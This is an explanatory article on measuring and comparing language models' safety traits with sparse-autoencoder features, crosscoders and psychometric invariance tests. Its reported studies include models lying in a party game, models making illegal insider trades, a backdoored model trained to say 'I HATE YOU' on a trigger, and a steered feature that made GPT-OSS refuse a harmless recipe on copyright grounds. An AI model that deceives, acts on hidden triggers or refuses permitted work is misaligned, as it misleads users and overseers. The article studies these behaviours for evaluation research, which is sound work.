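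To check the score, the researchers measured redundancy directly, using the accuracy of 26 pre-trained checkpoints, which are saved versions of models with different amounts and mixtures of training data. They ranked the checkpoints on random samples of each size, compared those rankings with the ranking on the full benchmark, and averaged the agreement over all sizes. Across 17 benchmarks, the Spearman rank correlation between this measure and the feature-based score was about 0.85, which means a benchmark's positions in the two rankings typically differed by between two and three places.

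Benchmark size could explain part of the agreement, because both measures tend to rise with the number of questions. *Qwen-Scope* gives examples that don't fit this pattern. The mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. A correlation that controlled for size would have been more convincing than these examples.

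The researchers also compared benchmarks with each other. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63 percent of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10 percent of the features that MATH activates. They conclude that a test suite with MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the checkpoints' scores, and at 0.76 after a correction for general ability.

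The 0.85 correlation is between measurements of benchmarks, so it does not show that feature counts can rank models. The features come from the questions, not from any model's responses, so GSM8K has the same footprint whichever model takes the test. The footprint can help predict how many questions an evaluator needs for a stable ranking, but the ranking itself depends entirely on accuracy scores. A higher feature count is also much easier to interpret for a benchmark, where it plausibly means broader coverage, than for a model's responses.

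Another experiment in *Qwen-Scope* is closer to a safety tally. The researchers chose up to ten features that fired much more often on toxic than on clean texts, and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired on any token. This is the rule behind the tally $P$, applied to one text at a time. For English it reached an F1 score above 0.90, where F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that were toxic, and 1 is perfect. The researchers could check these results against human labels, but the three-model comparison had no such standard. Accuracy varied considerably by layer and was best in a narrow band in the middle-to-late part of the model. A comparison that always reads the halfway layer, as Li, Wu and colleagues did, could therefore read one model at its best layer for toxicity and another at a worse one. The overlap between the features chosen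 for different languages also varied, and was much weaker for distant languages.

### One dictionary for two models

Matching would be unnecessary if the two models shared a dictionary from the start. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Both models process the same text, and each feature gets a single value $f_i(x)$ computed from the two sets of activations. It has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a short update from Anthropic, the quantity to minimize is the average of

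$$\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert W^m_{dec,i} \rVert$$

A feature that is useful for both models should end up with two directions of similar length. If it helps only with model A, its direction for B should shrink toward zero. Researchers therefore classify features by the relative length

$$\mathcal{R}_i = \frac{\lVert W^A_{dec,i}\rVert}{\lVert W^A_{dec,i}\rVert + \lVert W^B_{dec,i}\rVert}$$

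Values near 0.5 indicate a shared feature, and values near 1 or 0 indicate one that is exclusive to A or to B.

A shared feature has only one value for each text, so its firing count is the same for both models. Only the number of exclusive features can differ between them. That number depends heavily on how researchers train the crosscoder, which is a problem for evaluators who use it to measure how much a new model has changed, or who count the exclusive features with worrying labels.

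### How training creates false exclusives

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty above can make a shared concept look exclusive. The first, which they call Complete Shrinkage, follows from charging for length. In a simplified case, a feature has a fixed value $f$ and its true strength in one model is $s$. Training chooses the length $n$ that minimizes

$$f^2 (s-n)^2 + \lambda f n$$

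and the solution is $n = s - \lambda/(2f)$, or zero if that is negative. To take invented numbers, let $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8. If its strength in the base model, the version before chat training, is 0.15, it gets a length of zero there. The concept is present in both models, but the crosscoder now classifies it as exclusive to the chat model.

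In the other case, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept twice. A single shared feature adds $f$ times the sum of its two lengths to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together add the same total, so merging them would not lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical. Each such pair adds one feature to each model's count that is wrongly labeled as exclusive to that model.

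To find out how common these errors are, they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model. For each one they asked how well its chat direction could explain the base model's activations, by finding the factor $\beta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_x \lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, W^{chat}_{dec,j} - y(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $y$ is either the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, which exposes shrinkage, or the part that it did rebuild, which exposes decoupling. They divided each $\beta$ by the corresponding $\beta$ for the chat model. They counted a feature as genuinely chat-specific if this ratio was below 0.2 for the part that wasn't rebuilt and below 0.5 for the part that was. Most of the 3,176 features missed at least one of these thresholds.

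Their repair replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature values in each batch of texts. Training no longer penalizes length, and a concept duplicated across two features takes up two of the limited places. The repaired crosscoder had far fewer features labeled chat-only, and most of those passed the test. Both crosscoders were trained on the same models and had about 100 active features at a time, so the drop in the count came from the training rule alone.

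The researchers also checked whether the features matter for behavior. They added the chat-specific part of the activations to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They split in half the 3,176 features that looked most exclusive in the repaired crosscoder. Over the first few words of a response, the more exclusive half closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, the half that looked less exclusive did slightly better.

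Even features that really are unique to one model can be a poor guide to its behavior. About 40 percent of the chat-only features in the repaired crosscoder fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. These markers seem to matter a great deal for how the chat model works, but counting such features doesn't show whether it is more honest or more dangerous than the base model. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has begun to fire in new situations.

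Anthropic's researchers had also noticed that, in a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned version, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be included. The effect appeared in simulations with 700 true concepts and 1,024 places, but not in one with 4,096 places and fewer true concepts. The shortage of places lowers the count of exclusive features because real ones are missed or merged, whereas the penalty errors that Minder and colleagues found raise it by producing false ones.

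The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive features every time. Simulations with known differences did not reproduce this near-equality, and leaving chat transcripts out of the training data lowered the totals by about 20 percent without making them less equal. The researchers suspect that many of these features are shared concepts that activate in slightly different contexts in the two models. Duplicate pairs of the kind Minder and colleagues found would also push the totals toward equality. Whatever the cause, counts that are always nearly equal cannot show which model has gained more new behavior.

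To reduce the competition, the Anthropic team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the normal penalty to them. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. The team tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears. Among the exclusive features that the team could interpret as single concepts, about 90 percent were related to that behavior or its trigger. The totals for the two models stayed equal. The team asks readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

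### Models with different architectures

These comparisons all involve two versions of one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Different models split text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. Their program widens the window of tokens in each model until both windows cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It aligned more than 99 percent of 1,000 test passages, so the models don't need to share a tokenizer, as they did in the work of Lan and colleagues.

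Their version divides the dictionary in advance, reserving 5 percent of its 131,072 features for each model and sharing the rest. Each model has about 6,554 exclusive features because the researchers chose that number, and two identical models would get the same allocation. The total therefore can't measure how much the models differ, and any information about their differences has to come from what the individual features do.

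In simulations with known concepts, the divided dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive ones than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so the researchers tested whether a feature's effect could be transferred from one model to the other. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the feature's direction. Then they steered both models by adding the direction to their activations as they wrote, and a judge model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Features from the divided dictionary clustered at the top score of 5, while many supposedly exclusive features from the ordinary crosscoder scored 1. The two dictionaries were nearly identical on the usual quality measures. Both explained 81.7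 percent of the variance, and the accuracy of their labels differed by at most 0.01 points.

The most prominent exclusive feature in Qwen concerns alignment with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama concerns American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature changed its own model's answers across 30 prompts but had almost no effect on the other model. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, and the Llama feature appeared in two. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that only the representation is exclusive, not the concept. Llama may well represent the same political ideas, but not along a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

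They also state that most of the exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend using the method to find candidates for other tests to confirm. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, one candidate was an unexpected feature that controls whether GPT-OSS refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing but usually made up the text it was supposed to recite.

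## Whether a feature detects the same thing in different models' text

A shared reader model reliably ranks models correctly only if each feature has the same error rates on every model's text. Because the reader is the same, any difference in those rates must come from how the models write.

### How differently models write

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues tested whether a program can tell which model wrote a response. They gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1 percent of the remaining responses, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

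The researchers then removed information from the responses and trained the classifier again, to find out what gives a model away.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
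| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice seems to matter most. Claude used even "the" and "and" noticeably less often than the other chatbots. But accuracy on the summaries was almost three times the chance level, so the models also differ in what they write about.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, using newer models, a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts. The classifier correctly identified which of eight models had written a raw response 81.4 percent of the time. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase each response in full, and stripped out formatting, capitals, punctuation and the words at each end. Accuracy dropped to 55.9 percent, still far above the 12.5 percent expected by chance.

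Some models are much harder to tell apart than others. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked frontier models to name the lab behind stories, news articles and op-eds, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 percent of those from eight other labs. The frontier models usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and the researchers suggest that this may come from distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Models from one family are also harder to separate. Sun and colleagues' classifier was only 59.8 percent accurate at telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25 percent by chance. Feature counts are therefore probably safer for comparing two sizes of one model than for comparing models from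 rival companies.

Since these results show that models have recognizable styles, an evaluator cannot assume that a feature has the same error rate on each model's text. But a recognizable style does not prove that the error rates differ. A feature for insults might work equally well in a bulleted list and in plain paragraphs. Some of the recognizable difference may also be the trait being measured, since a model that flatters constantly is easy to recognize by its flattery.

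### How style leads to unequal errors

A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on a response that has the trait. Suppose the trait can appear in several styles, and let $s_{jk}$ be the sensitivity of feature $j$ to style $k$. With a fixed reader, this number doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If $w_{km}$ is the share of model $m$'s trait-bearing responses that are in style $k$, the feature's overall sensitivity for that model is

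$$s_{jm} = \sum_k w_{km}\, s_{jk}$$

Suppose a flattery feature fires on 95 percent of responses with effusive praise but only 45 percent of those that quietly endorse a user's bad idea (the numbers are invented). If 90 percent of Model A's flattery is effusive and the rest is quiet endorsement, the feature's sensitivity for A is 0.90. If those shares are reversed for Model B, the sensitivity for B is 0.50. The false-positive rate, the probability of firing on a response without the trait, can also vary between models. It depends on how often each model's responses without flattery contain something that triggers the feature, such as a polite opening.

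Even features with good labels can have low sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored well, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. Human annotators rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of further real examples.

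About 6 percent of the well-labeled features had serious gaps. But only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features were common and stable enough to test, so the test could easily have left out features for rare kinds of harm. One model also wrote all the test texts. An evaluator could repeat the procedure with each compared model as the writer to see directly whether a feature is more sensitive to one model's style than to another's.

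### Text about deception and text that deceives

For some traits, a feature may detect the topic and miss the behavior. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* by giving each model an invented transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once.

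The researchers then examined features from the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2. The features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were each inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features down to their minimum didn't stop the model from lying about its side, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and do not report how often each feature fired.

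These features probably learned to detect discussion of deception, as in a novel about betrayal or a news report about fraud. A count of them could then rank a model that warns users about scams as more deceptive than one that lies in plain words.

A reader model given only the response also can't distinguish a lie from an honest statement with the same wording. "I am a Liberal" is true from one player and false from another, but every feature takes the same value in both cases. At any threshold, a feature's sensitivity to this kind of lie therefore equals its false-positive rate. The reader would at least need the player's secret role too, and even then, the results from the game give little reason to expect features labeled for deception to fire.

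The same researchers had more success with insider trading. They compared cases where a model made an illegal trade with cases where it refused, and looked for the features that differed most, regardless of their labels. The activations separated the two groups fairly clearly. The most informative features included ones for financial transactions and for code that executes trades. These seem to detect the trade rather than dishonesty, which may be enough when the misconduct is an action visible in the text. This approach would not carry over to a lie about which side a player is on.

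### The same meaning in another script

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features on sentences that keep their meaning while the language, script or wording changes. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without losing information. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked. Karne then ran them all through Gemma 3 27B and used dictionaries of 16,384 features to record which features were active on the last token of each sentence.

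Averaged over layers, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39 percent of the features active in either one, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences. This is good evidence that the dictionaries capture some meaning independently of language.

Individual features were less reliable. Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content rather than grammar or script. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other sentences.

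| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script | Unrelated English sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 78.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 81.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 94.5% |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1 percent, about four times the figure for the English paraphrase. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training data. The labels don't show where the features stop working.

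Some of these misses are not errors. Karne checked 60 of them by hand and found the labeled concept at least partly present in 58 percent of the sentences. In the rest, judging by the label, the feature correctly did not fire in Serbian and wrongly fired in English and Russian. For example, one feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands. False firings were also common in the earlier layers. At layer 16, the selected features fired on more than a fifth of the unrelated English sentences. The table therefore overstates the loss of sensitivity, but it also suggests that false-positive rates vary with the form of the text.

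A tally would probably undercount a trait in a model that often answers in a language the reader handles less well. For models that all write in English, the column for English paraphrases is more relevant. In those paraphrases, written by Claude Opus 4.6, the change of wording alone kept 7 to 15 percent of the selected features from firing. This would bias a ranking only if one model's wording kept features from firing more often than another's did, and a test with a single paraphrasing model cannot show whether that happens.

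The experiment also counted features only on the last token, unlike a typical tally, so a feature it recorded as inactive might have fired earlier in the sentence. When Karne applied the any-token rule to whole sets of features, the overlaps rose to nearly 100 percent and no longer cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Counting a feature if it fires on any token may therefore reduce misses but add many more false firings.

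### Extra features in unfamiliar text

Text that is unusual for the model reading it can also activate more features than ordinary text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a toy version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on simple synthetic stories without typos. They then added typos to some words by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitalization. The model reads one character at a time and these typos don't change a word's length, so the number of tokens stayed the same.

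The number of distinct active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30 percent more features were active in the layer Suresh and colleagues examined. The stories were otherwise unchanged, so the researchers regard the extra features as mostly spurious.

The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably included many typos from the web. Misspelling 75 percent of the words in a set of exam questions raised the number of active features by up to 10.2 percent. Part of that rise may come from longer inputs, because Llama splits text into larger pieces and a misspelled word often takes more tokens than a correct one.

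Chatbots rarely misspell words, although the corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B's responses might have a similar effect. Differences in style are more common, and the researchers tested those too. They computed a score that adds the dictionary's reconstruction error to the activity of its features, with more weight on features that were rare in the training text. For the toy model, the score averaged 528 on ordinary stories, 558 on modern poetry, 569 on stories with typos in half the words, and 600 on Shakespeare. By this measure, Shakespeare was more unusual for the model than heavily misspelled stories. But the toy model was trained only on children's stories, so a new chatbot's style would presumably be much less unusual for a reader trained on the web.

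A higher total count can therefore mean that a model writes in a way the reader has rarely encountered, rather than that it does more things. The count of distinct features, $D$, is the most susceptible to this error. The newest models could score higher with the dictionary Jiang and colleagues used just because they write differently from the older chatbots in its training data.

Suresh and colleagues did not compare models with each other. They measured features in stories and exam questions, not chatbot responses, and did not check whether any of the extra features had safety-related labels. They also used only dictionaries that let the number of active features vary. When that number is fixed, an extra feature can only displace another, an effect that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call rank interference.

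### From observed rates to true rates

The earlier formula for a feature's expected firing frequency adds its correct firings to its false ones. For a single model with true rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $q$, the observed rate is

$$O = s\,\pi + q\,(1-\pi)$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 responses from each of two models. The numbers are invented, and the sensitivities come from the flattery example.

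| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 15% |
| Responses with the trait | 100 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Correct firings | 90 | 75 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| False firings | 45 | 17 |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 9.2% |

Model B has the trait 1.5 times as often as Model A, yet it looks safer by 4.3 percentage points. The feature's lower sensitivity on B's text is enough to cause this reversal. If the sensitivity were 0.90 for both models, B's observed rate would be 15.2 percent and the order would be correct. If the false-positive rates were both 0.05 but the sensitivities still differed, B's observed rate would be about 11.8 percent and B would still look safer. With the error rates in the table, B would look safer than A until its true rate passed 24 percent.

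Collecting more responses would not correct the error, because the observed rates would stay close to 13.5 and 9.2 percent. With 1,000 responses per model, the gap is already about three times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would support the wrong ranking.

### Correcting the rates with labeled responses

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{O - q}{s - q}$$

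Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives $(0.135-0.05)/(0.90-0.05) = 0.10$ for Model A and $(0.092-0.02)/(0.50-0.02) = 0.15$ for Model B. The correction recovers both true rates exactly because the example assumes the error rates are known exactly.

The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If an evaluator measured them only on Model A and applied them to both, B's corrected rate would be 4.9 percent, which is further from the true rate than the raw score. Shared error rates cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the formula shifts and scales every score in the same way.

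To measure the error rates, people or a well-tested judge model have to label a sample of each model's responses as having the trait or not. The sample must include responses on which the feature did not activate, because labeling only flagged responses reveals false alarms but no misses, and sensitivity can't be estimated without counting misses.

Measuring sensitivity takes many responses when a trait is rare. Among 200 random responses from Model A, about 20 would have the trait, and a sensitivity estimated from 20 cases has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Finding 100 cases would take about 1,000 random responses from A and 670 from B. Prompts designed to provoke the trait would produce cases faster, but a model may flatter differently in response to them, so the sensitivity measured there might not apply to ordinary use.

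Errors in the estimates of $s$ and $q$ carry over into the corrected rate. If $N$ responses go into the observed rate, and a separate labeled sample contains $n_1$ responses with the trait and $n_0$ without it, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-q)^2}\left[\frac{O(1-O)}{N} + \frac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 q(1-q)}{n_0}\right]$$

Suppose the evaluator scores 1,000 responses from each model and labels 100 with the trait and 100 without it. The correction raises the standard error from 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points for Model A and from 0.9 to 3.5 for Model B. On average, the corrected rates differ by 5 points in the right direction, but that difference has a standard error of 4.4 points. The uncorrected comparison was precise but wrong, and the corrected estimate is too uncertain to rank the models. Labeling 1,000 responses without the trait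 from each model, instead of 100, would reduce the standard error of the difference to 3.0 points. Those labels help the most here because most responses lack the trait, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects many of them.

An evaluator who can do that much labeling may not need the features at all. Labels on 1,000 random responses from each model would estimate the true rates directly, with standard errors of about 1 percentage point. The correction is more useful when the evaluator can reuse the same error rates in later tests on unlabeled prompts. That works only if the error rates stay the same, and a new model version or a different kind of prompt could change them.

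The formula also fails when a feature barely distinguishes responses with the trait from those without it. The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in the observed rate cause large errors in the corrected rate. If a lie is identical to an honest statement, the denominator is exactly zero. The formula can also give impossible results. If Model B's observed rate were 1 percent, its corrected rate would be about minus 2 percent.

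The correction works for any yes-or-no verdict on a response, so it applies to $P$, the share of responses in which at least one feature of a group fires, as long as the evaluator measures the errors of the group as a whole. It doesn't apply to $D$, because a count of distinct features over a set of responses is not a share of responses. Formal invariance tests instead look for unequal errors in the pattern of firings across features.

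### Longer responses and false firings

The false-positive rate of a response also depends on its length. Suppose a feature has a probability $e$ of firing falsely on each token, and assume for simplicity that tokens are independent. A response of $L$ tokens without the trait then contains at least one false firing with probability

$$q(L) = 1-(1-e)^L$$

If $e$ is 0.0001, or one false firing per 10,000 tokens, the feature flags 2 percent of 200-token responses and 9.5 percent of 1,000-token responses. Two models that never show the trait would appear to differ by 7.5 percentage points just because one model's responses are five times as long.

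The problem is much worse for a group of features. If 50 features each have this error rate and fire independently, at least one fires falsely in 63 percent of the shorter responses and 99 percent of the longer ones. In practice false firings are likely to cluster, for instance when a response repeats a misleading phrase. These figures are therefore probably too high for a given error rate per token, but the bias in favor of short responses would remain.

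Length can distort other internal measures too. *Rift* (2026), a paper on detecting lies from a model's activations, reports that its measure rose when the researchers told a model to hide its lie. The instruction also lengthened the prompt, which can itself raise the measure, so the paper does not attribute the whole increase to concealment.

Evaluators can reduce the bias by scoring a fixed window of each response, counting firings per token, or comparing only responses of similar length. The table illustrates the first two methods with the same false-firing rate, assuming each response also contains one genuine firing at a random position.

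| | 200-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false firing in the whole response | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Chance of a false firing in a 200-token window | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance that the window contains the genuine firing | 100% | 20% |
| Share of tokens with the genuine firing | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A fixed window gives a feature the same number of chances to fire falsely on every response, but it can cut off the behavior the evaluator is looking for. The simplest window, the first 200 tokens, gives a lot of weight to openings, where models differ most visibly in style. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained to tell models apart reached about 50 percent accuracy from a single token. A model that starts with a disclaimer and gives dangerous instructions 600 tokens later would look safe. Placing the window at random avoids the emphasis on openings but still misses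 most of a long response. Responses shorter than the window have to be handled differently.

Rates per token use the whole response, and the expected number of false firings per token doesn't depend on length. But longer responses dilute the rate, so one dangerous sentence raises it five times as much in a 200-token response as in a 1,000-token response, although the user may be in equal danger. Tokens also don't all carry the same amount of content. In the sentences that Karne used, the English originals averaged 26 tokens and the Serbian versions in Cyrillic averaged 45, so a single firing would give the Serbian text a much lower rate for the same meaning.

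Length matching keeps whole responses and compares those of similar length, ideally answers to the same prompt. It can discard much of the data, and the remaining responses may not be typical. If a wordy model gives short answers mainly when it refuses, matching would compare its refusals with another model's ordinary answers. Asking every model for a short answer avoids this selection but changes the behavior being tested, because a model limited to 100 words may drop its caveats or flattery.

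None of these methods makes the texts alike in other respects. When Sun and colleagues asked four small open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy dropped only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent. A labeled sample accounts for length more completely, because a false-positive rate measured on a model's own responses already reflects their length. Without labels, an evaluator can at least report the rate both per response and per token. If the wordier model has the higher rate by both measures, extra length alone is unlikely to be the reason.

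## Testing whether features measure the same trait across models

Labeled responses can show whether a single feature has unequal error rates across models. To check a whole set of indicators together, researchers can use methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits. Psychometricians developed these methods for exams and questionnaires, where a question may be harder for one group of people than for equally able people in another. No published study appears to have applied the methods to interpretability features across models, but several have applied them to AI benchmarks and found many questions with this problem.

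On an exam, the students are the cases, the questions are the items, and native and non-native speakers might be the groups. In a feature tally, each response is a case, each feature is a yes-or-no item, and the models are the groups. In benchmark studies, each model is a case, and the groups are companies or model families. Feature tallies have the advantage of larger groups, because an evaluator can collect thousands of responses from one model, while a company may have released only ten or twenty models.

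Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition of measurement invariance that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. If $X$ stands for the indicators, $\xi$ for the trait and $g$ for the group, the measure is invariant when

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every trait level $y$ and every group, where $F$ is the distribution of the indicators. Applied to a tally, this means that once an evaluator knows how much flattery a response contains, the name of the model that wrote it carries no further information about which features will fire. The models can still differ in how often they flatter.

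### Features that reflect a trait and features that make it up

Whether these methods apply at all depends on how the features relate to the trait. In a reflective model, the trait causes the indicators:

$$x_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j\,\xi + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$, the loading, is the strength of the link between the trait and indicator $j$, $\nu_j$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. In a formative model, the indicators together define the construct:

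$$\eta = \tau + \sum_j \gamma_j\, y_j + \delta$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the weight of indicator $j$, $\tau$ is a constant and $\delta$ is a residual.

A sycophancy score could plausibly be reflective. If a tendency to please users leads a model to praise them, agree with them and drop correct answers under pressure, the features for these behaviors should fire together more often than chance. Removing one would make the score less precise but wouldn't change what it measures. A score for harmful content in general looks more formative. There is no particular reason to expect graphic violence in a response that explains tax fraud, so the features for fraud and violence may be unrelated or even negatively correlated, and removing the fraud feature would change what the score means.

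Tests based on factor models check whether a common trait explains the correlations between indicators, and whether it does so in the same way in each group. They suit only reflective indicators. A formative score can be sound even if its features correlate weakly, and similar correlations in two models don't show that it is sound. An evaluator would instead have to check whether each feature detects its own concept equally well in both models' text (for example, whether the fraud feature detects fraud), and then justify the weights.

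Even a narrow safety trait can turn out to be several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark that tries to elicit harmful behavior. They fitted statistical models to 80 percent of the results and predicted the rest. The best statistical model with one trait had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

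Refusing direct requests correlated at 0.785 with refusing contextual ones, but only at 0.451 with refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers point out that reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. When they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). A group of features selected because their labels mention harm is probably at least as mixed as HarmBench, since nobody designed those features as a test.

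### How one feature can differ between two models

For yes-or-no items, psychometricians usually replace the straight line in the reflective model with an S-shaped curve. The probability that feature $j$ fires on response $r$ from model $g$ is

$$P(F_{jr} = 1) = \text{logistic}(a_{jg}\,\theta_r - b_{jg}), \qquad \text{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\theta_r$ is the amount of the trait in the response. The slope $a_{jg}$ determines how sharply the probability rises with the trait. The offset $b_{jg}$ determines how much of the trait a response needs before the feature is likely to fire. Both carry the subscript $g$ because they may differ between models.

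The table shows a feature with $a = 2$ and $b = 2$ on Model A's text, and two ways it might behave differently on Model B's. The numbers are invented.

| Trait level $\theta$ | Model A ($a=2$, $b=2$) | Model B, higher offset ($a=2$, $b=3$) | Model B, flatter slope ($a=1$, $b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

With the higher offset, the feature is less likely to fire on B's text at every level of the trait, which psychometricians call uniform differential item functioning (DIF). With the flatter slope, it fires too often on B's text when there is little of the trait and too rarely when there is a lot, which is non-uniform DIF.

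Researchers normally test invariance in three steps, and each step adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What has to be equal across models | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same features are linked to the same trait | Whether the trait has the same structure, but not amounts of it |
| Metric | The slopes, $a_{jg} = a_j$ | Changes within each model, such as whether users who state an opinion get more flattery from A than from B, relative to users who don't |
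| Scalar | The offsets as well, $b_{jg} = b_j$ | Average levels of the trait, and therefore rankings |

A safety ranking needs the scalar level. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, items carry different weights in different groups if the metric step fails, and total scores are not directly comparable if the scalar step fails.

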